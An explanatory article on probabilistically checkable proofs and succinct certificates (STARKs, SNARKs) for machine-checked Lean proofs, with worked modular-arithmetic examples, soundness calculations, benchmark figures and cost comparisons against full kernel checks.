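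Second, acceptance is evidence that the statement has a correct proof, not that the delivered file is free of errors. The check usually misses a few damaged digits in a transparent proof, but they do no harm because a program can recover each digit of a correct proof from the others.

### What the PCP theorem says

Within about a year, other researchers had reduced the number of places the verifier reads to a constant. This result is the *PCP theorem*, where PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proofs. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states it for a question about graphs. A graph is a set of n points, some joined by lines, and the question is whether the points can be colored with at most three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color.

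The theorem says that there are a verifier and a constant γ > 0 with these properties:

- If the graph has such a coloring, there is an encoded proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- If it has none, the verifier rejects every supposed proof with probability at least γ.
- The verifier uses O(log n) random bits, reads O(1) bits of the proof and runs in polynomial time, and the proof's length is polynomial in n.

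O(1) means that the number of bits read has a fixed limit, the same for a graph with a hundred points as for one with a trillion. O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. With c · log₂ n random bits, the verifier can make n^c different choices, so it can only ever read from a polynomial number of places, and the proof doesn't need to be longer than that.

Coloring is *NP-complete*, so a program can translate any NP question into a coloring question. One NP question is whether a statement has a proof that a given checker accepts within n steps. The theorem therefore covers formal proofs in general, and theorists usually write it as NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)). *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, mentions Johan Håstad's 1997 result that the verifier needs to read only three bits. In Håstad's version, a false proof passes with probability just above 1/2, and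 the verifier occasionally rejects a correct one.

The translation needs a fixed mechanical procedure for checking the original proof. Lean's kernel is one, but there is none for a prose proof, which mathematicians check by judgement. The translation also needs an exact statement of what is being proved. The verifier in the theorem reads only a few bits of the proof, but it reads the whole graph, which serves as the statement.

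Proofs of the PCP theorem are known to be hard. The one by Amireddy and colleagues is simple enough that the instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover fit on about a page each. Lean has also checked a version of the proof in full, so the theorem that justifies spot checks is formally verified.

### Turning a computation into polynomials

*Anatomy of a STARK, Part 4*, a tutorial on a modern system of this kind, sets out how the encoding works. In outline:

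1. The prover runs the checker and writes the run as a table, with one row for each step.
2. An equation expresses what makes each row a correct successor of the row before.
3. The prover finds a polynomial that passes through the values in the table and computes its values at many other points.
4. The verifier picks random points and tests the equation there.

A small computation shows why this works. Starting from 3 and squaring three times, keeping only the remainder on division by 97 each time, gives 3, 9, 81, 62. The last value is 62 because 81² = 6,561 = 67 · 97 + 62. A cheating prover who wants the verifier to accept 95 as the result offers 3, 9, 80, 95. Only the second step is false, since 9² is 81, and 80² does leave a remainder of 95.

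From here on, all arithmetic is modulo 97, so 97 counts as 0 and 96 is the same as −1. Because 97 is prime, one can also divide by any number except 0. The prover assigns the four rows to the points 1, 22, 96 and 75. These are successive powers of 22, and the next power is 1 again.

| Point x | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 22 | 9 | 9 |
| 96 | 81 | 80 |
| 75 | 62 | 95 |

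Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 passes through four given values. For the true table it is

a(x) = 77x³ + 76x² + 78x + 63,

and for the false one it is 17x³ + 19x² + 90x + 71. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three points. These two agree only at 1, 10 and 22. The two tables have half their rows in common, but the encoded versions differ at 94 of the 97 points.

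The verifier doesn't know the true polynomial, but it can test whether each value is the square of the one before. Multiplying a row's point by 22 gives the next row's point, so a(22x) is the value that follows a(x). In a correct table, a(22x) − a(x)² is therefore 0 at x = 1, 22 and 96. The last row, x = 75, has no next value to compare.

A polynomial that is 0 at a point r is a multiple of x − r. If the squaring is right, a(22x) − a(x)² must then be a multiple of Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 22)(x − 96), and the prover can supply a polynomial q of degree at most 3 with

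a(22x) − a(x)² = Z(x)q(x).

For the true table, q(x) = 85x³ + 60x² + 10x + 87. Suppose the verifier draws x = 5. It reads a(5) = 47, a(22 · 5) = a(13) = 51, and q(5) = 40. The left side is 51 − 47² = 73. The right side is Z(5) · q(5) = 77 · 40 = 73, so the test passes.

With the false table, no q can make the two sides equal everywhere, because at x = 22 the left side is 80 − 9² = −1, whereas Z(22) is 0. The difference between the two sides is therefore a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 6, which is 0 at no more than six points. So checking a random x exposes the false table with probability at least 91/97, or about 94%, whatever q the prover chose.

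A prover can reach this limit but not exceed it. The equation always holds at 1 and 96, where the false table has correct steps. A polynomial of degree 3 has four coefficients, so the prover can choose them to make the equation hold at any four other points. A less careful cheating prover might divide by Z and drop the remainder. That gives q(x) = 2x³ − 20x² + 21x + 10, and the equation then holds only at 1 and 96. At x = 5, for example, the left side is 93 and the right side is 81.

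The verifier reads three numbers in this test, however many rows the table has. It also has to compute Z(x), which would be slow if it had to multiply one factor for every row. Using powers of 22 avoids this because the product of the factors simplifies to Z(x) = (x⁴ − 1)/(x − 75). For N rows, the exponent 4 becomes N, and a computer can find x^N with about 2 · log₂ N multiplications. LambdaClass' *Diving DEEP FRI in the STARK world* works through a similar chain of squares modulo 17 by hand, including this simplification.

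### Testing that the values come from a polynomial

The argument so far assumed that a and q are polynomials of degree at most 3. In the toy example, the prover could send their coefficients. In a run with a billion steps, there would be about a billion coefficients, more than the verifier should have to read. The prover instead supplies a long table of values for each polynomial, and the verifier looks up the entries it needs. But a table can contain any numbers, so its entries may not come from a polynomial of the required degree.

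A cheat can easily exploit this by keeping the false a and filling in the table for q point by point, dividing a(22x) − a(x)² by Z(x) wherever Z(x) isn't 0. The equation then holds at 96 of the 97 points and fails only at 22. But no polynomial of degree at most 3 agrees with this table for q at more than seven points.

The verifier therefore needs a *low-degree test*. A direct test of degree d would compare d + 2 values, which is no saving when d is a billion. A common solution is to halve the degree again and again, with the prover's help. Any polynomial splits into its even and odd powers. For the honest q these are

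q(x) = (60x² + 87) + x(85x² + 10).

The verifier picks a random number β, say 2. The prover replaces x² by y and adds β times the second bracket to the first, which gives 60y + 87 + 2(85y + 10) = 36y + 10. The degree has fallen from 3 to 1. To check that the prover has done this correctly, the verifier picks a random x and reads the old table at x and −x and the new table at x². The rule is

new(x²) = (old(x) + old(−x))/2 + β · (old(x) − old(−x))/(2x).

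At x = 5 the old values are 40 and 30, so the right side is 35 + 2 = 37. The new value at 25 is 36 · 25 + 10 = 910, which is also 37 modulo 97. Another round, with β = 3, turns 36y + 10 into 10 + 3 · 36 = 118, which is 21 modulo 97. This is a constant, so the halving ends. A polynomial of degree one million takes about 20 rounds.

If the original table is far from every polynomial of the permitted degree, nearly every choice of β leaves a table that is far from every polynomial of half that degree. To end with a constant, the prover must then break the rule at many points, and random checks are likely to find at least one of them. This argument requires a prime much larger than 97.

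Proofs of the PCP theorem mostly use polynomials in several variables and a different test. The prover supplies the table of values and, for every straight line through the space of points, a polynomial in one variable that should describe the values along that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, then checks whether the line's polynomial matches the table at that point. Amireddy and colleagues cite the guarantee that if the test rejects with a sufficiently small probability δ, the table differs from some low-degree polynomial in at most a fraction 4δ of its entries.

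Using polynomials in several variables also helps reduce what the verifier reads from a few numbers to a few bits. A polynomial in one variable that passes through N rows can have degree N − 1, so each value must be a number from a set larger than N, and writing it takes more than log₂ N bits. If the rows fill a grid in many dimensions, the degree and the numbers can be far smaller. Amireddy and colleagues then encode each number again, so that the verifier can test facts about it without reading all its bits.

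### The first and last values

A table can also pass the squaring test but record a different computation from the one requested. For example, 4, 16, 62, 61 is a valid chain of squares modulo 97, but it starts from 4 instead of 3. The verifier therefore has to confirm that a(1) is 3 and that a(75) is the result the prover claims.

Looking up these two entries isn't enough, because a low-degree test only shows that a table is close to a polynomial. A prover could change one entry in the correct table for a, writing 95 instead of 62 at the point 75, and random readings would very probably miss it.

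The remedy is for the verifier to divide again. If a(1) = 3, then a(x) − 3 is a multiple of x − 1, and (a(x) − 3)/(x − 1) is a polynomial of degree at most 2. For the honest table it is 77x² + 56x + 37. The prover doesn't have to supply another table, because the verifier can compute any value of the quotient from a(x). At x = 5 it gets (47 − 3)/4 = 11. The verifier runs the low-degree test on these quotients, then does the same with (a(x) − 62)/(x − 75) for the last value. If the prover claims 95 when a(75) is 62, the quotients agree with a polynomial of degree at most 2 at no more than three points, and the low-degree test detects the false claim.

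When the computation is a run of a proof checker, the first row contains the formal statement and the last row contains the checker's verdict, "accepted". The checks on these two rows therefore tie the encoded proof to the theorem the verifier asked for.

### From squaring to a proof checker

A proof checker does more than square numbers, so its table has a column for each number the machine is working with, and the equations must cover every kind of instruction.

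Some instructions look unsuitable for polynomials. Suppose a step takes x and returns y = 1/x, or 0 if x is 0. Modulo 97, the only direct formula is y = x⁹⁵, whose degree is inconveniently high. But the equations only have to recognize a correct y, and two of degree 3 do so:

x(xy − 1) = 0 and y(xy − 1) = 0.

If x isn't 0, the first equation means xy must be 1. If x is 0, the second equation reduces to −y = 0, so y must be 0. *Anatomy of a STARK, Part 4* uses this example to show that the polynomial needed to check a step can be much simpler than the one needed to compute it.

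A checker may use a lemma that it stored in memory a million steps earlier, so comparing neighboring rows won't reveal whether it has read the lemma back correctly. Babai and colleagues solve this by adding a second copy of the table, reordered so that each reading of a memory location is next to the previous use of that location. Any contradiction is then between neighboring rows. Further equations ensure that both copies contain the same rows.

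Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues built a working system of this kind. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup* points out that checking can take much less time than the computation only if the computation has a short description, such as a small program that runs for a long time. A proof checker meets this condition well because its code stays the same however long the proof is. The verifier does have to know that code. If a faulty checker accepts an invalid proof, the encoded run can still pass every test.

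### Soundness error and repetition

The *soundness error* of a spot check is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. In the toy example, the squaring test alone has a soundness error of 6/97, about 6%, assuming that a and q are polynomials. A larger prime reduces this error. A false table with N rows can pass at up to 2N − 2 points, so with a billion rows and a set of 2^64 numbers to draw from, the chance of drawing one of those points is about one in nine billion. The low-degree tests have their own errors, which often determine how many readings the verifier needs.

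Repeating the whole check also reduces the error. If the error is 1/2 for one run, it is (1/2)²⁰, or just under one in a million, for 20 independent runs. Each run needs new random choices, since reading the same places again gives no new information. Getting the error below one in a million takes five runs if a single run has a soundness error of 6/97, and 1,375 runs if a single run catches a false statement only 1% of the time. The PCP theorem is useful even when γ is small because the number of repetitions depends on γ and the desired error, not on the length of the proof.

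A soundness error of one in a million applies to each attempt, so it may be too high when an AI system can make many attempts. A prover that submits a million encoded proofs of false statements to a verifier with 20 runs has about a 61% chance of getting at least one accepted. With 40 runs per attempt, that chance falls to about one in a million. The recipient should therefore set a limit on attempts before choosing the number of runs.

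### Fixing the proof before the questions

All of these probabilities assume the prover has settled on its tables before the verifier picks any random numbers. Suppose it hasn't, and it answers questions one at a time over a network. When the verifier asks about x = 5, a cheating prover looks up a(5) = 17 and a(13) = 91 in its false table, calculates that q(5) = 39 would satisfy the equation, and passes by sending 39. It can do this for any x except 22, where it can give the true value of a(96), which is 81, so repeating the check doesn't help the verifier catch it.

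The random number β in the low-degree test has to stay unknown for the same reason. A cheating prover that knows β in advance can add (x − β)h(x²) to an honest polynomial, where h is any function. This changes the even part by −βh and the odd part by h, and the two changes cancel when the prover combines the parts. The combined table would then look like a perfect low-degree polynomial even if the original table was nowhere near one.

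An encoded proof stored on the recipient's own disk can't change in response to questions. But it is longer than the original proof, so it may be more convenient to leave it with the prover. Babai and colleagues considered a prover that computes its answers on request, and suggested running a second copy of it separately. The verifier puts all its questions to the first copy, then picks one at random and puts it to the second, which hasn't received the others. The verifier rejects if the answers differ, and repeats the procedure many times. With AI systems, the recipient would have to make sure that the two copies can't communicate.

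Most systems use a *commitment* instead, a short value that keeps the prover from changing its tables later. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, forming a Merkle tree. It sends this last hash to the verifier before the verifier asks for any entries. When the verifier later asks for an entry, the prover sends it with the neighboring hash at each level of the tree, so that the verifier can recompute the last hash and check that it matches the one sent earlier. For a table with a billion entries, that takes about 30 hashes. In the low-degree test, the prover commits to each new table before the verifier reveals the next β.

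The PCP theorem holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the proof is fixed. Using a Merkle tree to fix the proof adds the assumption that the prover can't find two different contents with the same hash.

Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows how any computation can have a short certificate of correctness that people can check without interacting with the prover. The prover feeds its commitment into a hash function and uses the output in place of the verifier's random choices, so it can't know them before it has fixed its tables. However, it can make small changes to the tables in private and start again until it gets questions it can pass. Such a certificate therefore needs a far smaller soundness error than a live check, in which the verifier sees every attempt. The system by Ben-Sasson and colleagues aims for 2^−128. At that level, a prover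 that made a billion billion attempts would have less than a one in a hundred billion billion chance of success.

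## When spot-checking is worth adding to a full check

Spot checks are meant for a verifier too weak to check a whole proof, but a proof assistant's kernel is already a weak verifier. It is a small program that needs no mathematical insight, and it checks every step, so there is no sampling error. Con-leche, the kernel with its own consistency proof, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, which costs about one cent at 5 cents an hour per thread. Spot-checking Mathlib instead can therefore save a verifier at most about one cent and 100 seconds. It also introduces a small chance of error, and encoding the proof for spot-checking takes far more than 100 seconds of work.

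Faster checkers are shrinking even this saving. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares three dozen checkers on the complete Mathlib export, a 5.9-gigabyte file with 112 million lines. It counts each checker's processor instructions and converts them to seconds at a fixed rate, which ignores any gain from running several threads. By this measure, Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes, con-leche takes 17 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. Nano-lean takes about 16 seconds on navier-stokes-euler, an export about a quarter the size of Mathlib's, and it rejects all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs.

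Spot-checking can help only when the recipient lacks the proof or an ordinary computer to check it, or when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### From the theorem to a short certificate

Practical systems deliver a short certificate, now usually called a *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), instead of the whole encoded proof. They combine hash commitments, which Joe Kilian first used for this purpose in 1992, with Micali's method for avoiding back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The certificate already contains the answers to the random questions, so the verifier reads all of it.

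A SNARK is called an "argument" because its guarantee is weaker than the PCP theorem's, holding only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. Certificates for false statements exist, and the verifier relies on nobody being able to find one. A full check by a kernel doesn't need this assumption. This matters if the recipient wants a certificate because the AI system is much more capable than they are, since such a system might also find a weakness that cryptographers have missed.

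To make a SNARK for a Lean proof, somebody has to express a run of a proof checker as equations. They can write the equations by hand for a specific checker, or run an existing checker in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM), a simulated processor that comes with equations for each of its instructions. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which a compiler turns the program into a table of instructions and an executor expands it into a table of the whole run. The equations describe this second table.

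### The overhead for Lean proofs

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first such system for Lean, with equations written by hand. It produced certificates for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, taking up to 4.5 minutes per theorem. Each certificate was short enough to fit in the margin of a book. But zkPi left out several features of Lean, including quotient types, which Mathlib uses widely.

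Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoided this limitation by running nanoda, an existing checker for the full Lean language, inside a zkVM called SP1. They measured two kinds of certificate. The first, a *STARK*, is a few megabytes and relatively quick to make. A further step turns it into the second, which is about 4 kilobytes and also hides the proof.

| Theorem | Direct check | Making the STARK | Checking the STARK | Making the short certificate | Checking the short certificate |
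|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-not-not-A implies not-A | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 58 ms | 15 min | 292 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 151 ms | 19 min | 274 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 135 ms | 16 min | 276 ms |

Making a STARK took 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as checking the Lean proof directly. Even checking the finished STARK took about 50 times as long as the direct check, so Wang and colleagues conclude that running Lean's checker is currently faster.

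These are tiny theorems, and a longer proof would change the comparison. Most of the 15 to 19 minutes goes into a step that stays the same size however long the Lean proof is. The time to check the short certificate should also stay near 0.3 seconds, while a direct check gets slower as proofs grow. But making the STARK gets slower too. If the factor of 46,000 held for Mathlib, con-leche's 800 thread-seconds would become more than a year on one thread. That extrapolation is rough, and GPUs could shorten the time considerably.

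Wang and colleagues also wrote their own checker for a much simpler logic, in a language designed for such certificates. It took 67 seconds for the third theorem and could not produce a certificate for the irrationality of √2.

The *Ix* project aims to produce certificates of about one kilobyte that anyone can check in under 100 milliseconds, whatever the size of the Lean code. Its example, a certificate for Fermat's Last Theorem, had to wait for a complete Lean proof. Anthropic's proof removes that obstacle, but a prover would still have to encode a check of 13 million lines. The developers describe *Ix* as unfinished and warn against using it for any purpose.

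### Where a certificate could help

**The verifier doesn't have enough memory.** Checking the Riemann proof with comparator takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than a phone has. But a full checker that uses less memory may be enough. Kefir, one of the checkers in the arena, handles Mathlib's 5.9-gigabyte export with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and a version that web browsers can run needs only slightly more. The phone's owner can also rely on several people with larger machines to run the check.

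A certificate is easier to justify for a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Many computers repeat each of the program's steps, so long computations are very expensive, and the program can't consult a mathematician. Suppose it holds a reward for the first proof of some theorem and has to pay out automatically. The arena includes a Lean checker written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, but that checker declined the Mathlib test. The program could check a short certificate instead of running a Lean checker on the blockchain.

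**Thousands of verifiers would repeat the same check.** Let c be the cost of a full check, kc the cost of encoding it, and v the cost of checking the certificate. For N verifiers, the certificate is cheaper if Nc > kc + Nv, which means

N > kc/(c − v).

When v is much smaller than c, this condition reduces to N > k. Proof length drops out because a longer proof adds work to both methods. With k = 46,000, the certificate saves work overall only if more than about 46,000 verifiers use it, not counting any savings on downloads.

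For mathematics, a few independent full checks are nearly as good as thousands. Once four checkers had accepted the Riemann proof and dozens of people had compiled it, another 10,000 runs would have added little. A blockchain is different because its users don't want to rely on any chosen group of checkers. Lean's *ArkLib*, a page about a library for verifying such certificate systems, describes a future in which Ethereum's computers check one certificate instead of rerunning every transaction.

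**The proof has to stay secret.** Extra full checks can replace a certificate only if the owner is willing to show the proof to a reviewer. In a *zero-knowledge* certificate, the prover uses random values to hide the underlying data, so the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could use one to prove that its program is correct without publishing the proof, which might reveal how the program works. They also suggest that a security researcher could prove that an attack exists without giving attackers the method, as Google did in March 2026 for a faster quantum algorithm against elliptic-curve cryptography.

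Some information can still leak. Wang and colleagues' certificates include the number of declarations in the Lean file and a hash of the file. Someone who guesses the file's exact contents can use the hash to confirm the guess.

A recipient who doesn't trust whoever ran the kernel can run it again if they have the proof. Otherwise, they can ask several groups to check the proof. If three groups using different checkers each have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting that a kernel accepted the proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is one in a million.

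If two groups run the same checker on the same proof and report different verdicts, the recipient can settle the disagreement with very little work. Both groups commit to a record of their runs, and the recipient compares the state of the two machines halfway through. If the states agree, the runs diverge in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The recipient repeats this on the half where they diverge until one instruction is left, then runs it. Nano-lean's run on Mathlib takes about 378 billion instructions, so 39 halvings are enough. Like debate, this method needs at least one honest party, but it avoids most of the work of encoding.

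**The computation is far longer than any existing proof.** The prover's cost grows with the length of the computation, so encoding is very expensive in this case, even though this is where it looks most attractive. Checking the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples took around 16,000 processor hours, or $800 at 5 cents an hour. If producing a certificate took 46,000 times as long, it would take 736 million processor hours and cost about $37 million. Several independent full checks would be much cheaper.

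The argument changes when a full proof would be too long to write down. In a planning task, for example, every known kind of proof that no plan exists may be exponentially long. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check such a claim in a reasonable time by asking a powerful prover a series of random questions. This works for any yes-or-no question that a computer can decide with a moderate amount of memory, even if deciding it would take an enormous amount of time. The prover still has to do that computation, but the verifier has no full check to run instead. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive certification to a model checker, a program that examines the possible states of a system for violations of a rule.

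### Training a model to convince a verifier

A SNARK requires nothing new from the AI system that found the proof, because ordinary software can do the encoding. Alternatively, developers can train the model itself to give an answer and then try to show that it is right by answering questions from the verifier, a fixed program. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *self-proving model*.

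The definition requires the verifier to reject a wrong answer to any question, from any prover, except with a small probability s, but it only requires the model to succeed on average. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers to typical questions, at least a share β − s of all those answers is correct. A user can therefore trust an accepted answer without knowing how often the model is right, but may have to discard correct answers that come without a valid proof.

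Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. Take 8,051 and 679, whose greatest common divisor is 97. The model has to supply 97 and two whole numbers, here −1 and 12, with

−1 · 8,051 + 12 · 679 = 97.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 97 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 8,051 and 679 also divides the left side, which equals 97, so it can't be larger than 97. If the model claimed that the answer was 1, it couldn't give whole numbers that satisfy the equation, because the left side would always be a multiple of 97.

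A very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, was trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

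The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate greatest common divisors. Models trained on only the first few steps also proved some answers that required more, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps. Learning from the verifier's results was slow, and it works only if the model already produces some valid proofs, since it learns only from those.

The experiment provides little evidence about spot-checking, because its verifier makes no random queries. The two whole numbers are an ordinary witness, so the soundness error is zero. The experiment does show that a model can usually get the answer right and still fail to prove it, and that training can close most of that gap. Training on a verifier's verdicts has since become common for large models. But Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task, whereas Lean's kernel can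 check proofs of any statement that someone can formalize.

Later work changes who does the proving or the checking. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) lets a model's owner prove statistical claims about the model without training it as a prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who can make mistakes. The last two don't use the fixed, hand-written verifier that makes accepted answers so reliable in the divisor experiment.

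### Errors that a certificate can't remove

Encoding does not correct a wrong formal statement. The recipient also has to confirm which statement the certificate is for. In the system by Wang and colleagues, the certificate contains a short value calculated from the theorem, which the recipient should recalculate from their own copy of the statement, including the definitions.

A certificate shows that a particular program accepted some input, so it is only as reliable as that program. For example, Wang and colleagues recount that the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the program used to certify Google's quantum algorithm. Trail of Bits used the bugs to make a valid certificate for an even more efficient algorithm that it did not have.

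The same could happen with Lean. Wang and colleagues used a version of nanoda from September 2025, long before its developers fixed the mistake that let it accept the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. If that version already had the mistake, the false disproof could have received a certificate. Someone with the full proof can recheck it with an updated or different kernel, but someone with only the certificate must ask the prover for a new one.

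The encoding software must also be trusted. Nethermind's *formal verification of halo2 circuits in lean* reports a critical bug in the equations that the blockchain company Scroll used for a standard hash function. The bug would have let a prover claim any output for the hash. Scroll generated all the certificates itself, so nobody outside the company could exploit the bug. The company has since replaced the equations.

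Formal proof can reduce this risk as well. The checker in *Ix* is based on con-leche and has its own consistency proof, but that proof doesn't cover the part that turns the checker's run into a certificate. Until somebody verifies that part, a recipient who can run con-leche directly has less to trust by doing so than by relying on the certificate.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Would several full checks do as well? | What to require |
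|---|---|---|
| One recipient has the proof and a suitable computer | Yes | The full proof, for checking with different kernels |
| Many people want to rely on a published theorem | Yes | The full proof and public results from several groups |
| A phone or other small device needs the result | Usually | Public results, or a certificate if the device has to decide alone |
| Many machines have to agree without trusting a chosen group | No | A certificate, preferably from a verified checker |
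| The proof has to stay secret | Only if a trusted reviewer may see it | A zero-knowledge certificate |
| Two groups disagree about a long run | Yes, if the recipient can afford one | Records of both runs, to find where they diverge |
| Any full proof would be too long to write down | No | An interactive proof, if the prover can afford it |

Con-leche's check of the Riemann proof took about 3.5 thread-hours, which costs 17 cents at 5 cents per thread-hour. Downloading the 7.7-gigabyte compressed export adds 39 cents at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte. If encoding the run takes 46,000 times as much computation as the check, it would cost about $8,000 and take ten weeks on 96 threads. Each verifier could then check the 4-kilobyte certificate for almost nothing. Reading the formal statement costs $10 per person if it takes six minutes and an expert's time costs $100 an hour.

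| Cost | 1 verifier | 10,000 verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Every verifier runs a full check | $0.56 | $5,600 |
| One prover makes a certificate for everyone | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Ten groups run full checks and publish the results | $5.60 | $5.60 |
| Every verifier reads the statement, whichever method they use | $10 | $100,000 |

On these assumptions, a certificate becomes cheaper than individual full checks at about 14,000 verifiers. If better software and hardware cut the overhead by a factor of ten, the certificate would cost $800, which is clearly cheaper than individual checks for 10,000 verifiers who refuse to rely on anyone else, but still far more expensive than ten public checks. For 10,000 people, reading the statement costs over ten times as much as either the certificate or the individual checks, and no encoding can reduce that cost by making the statement shorter.
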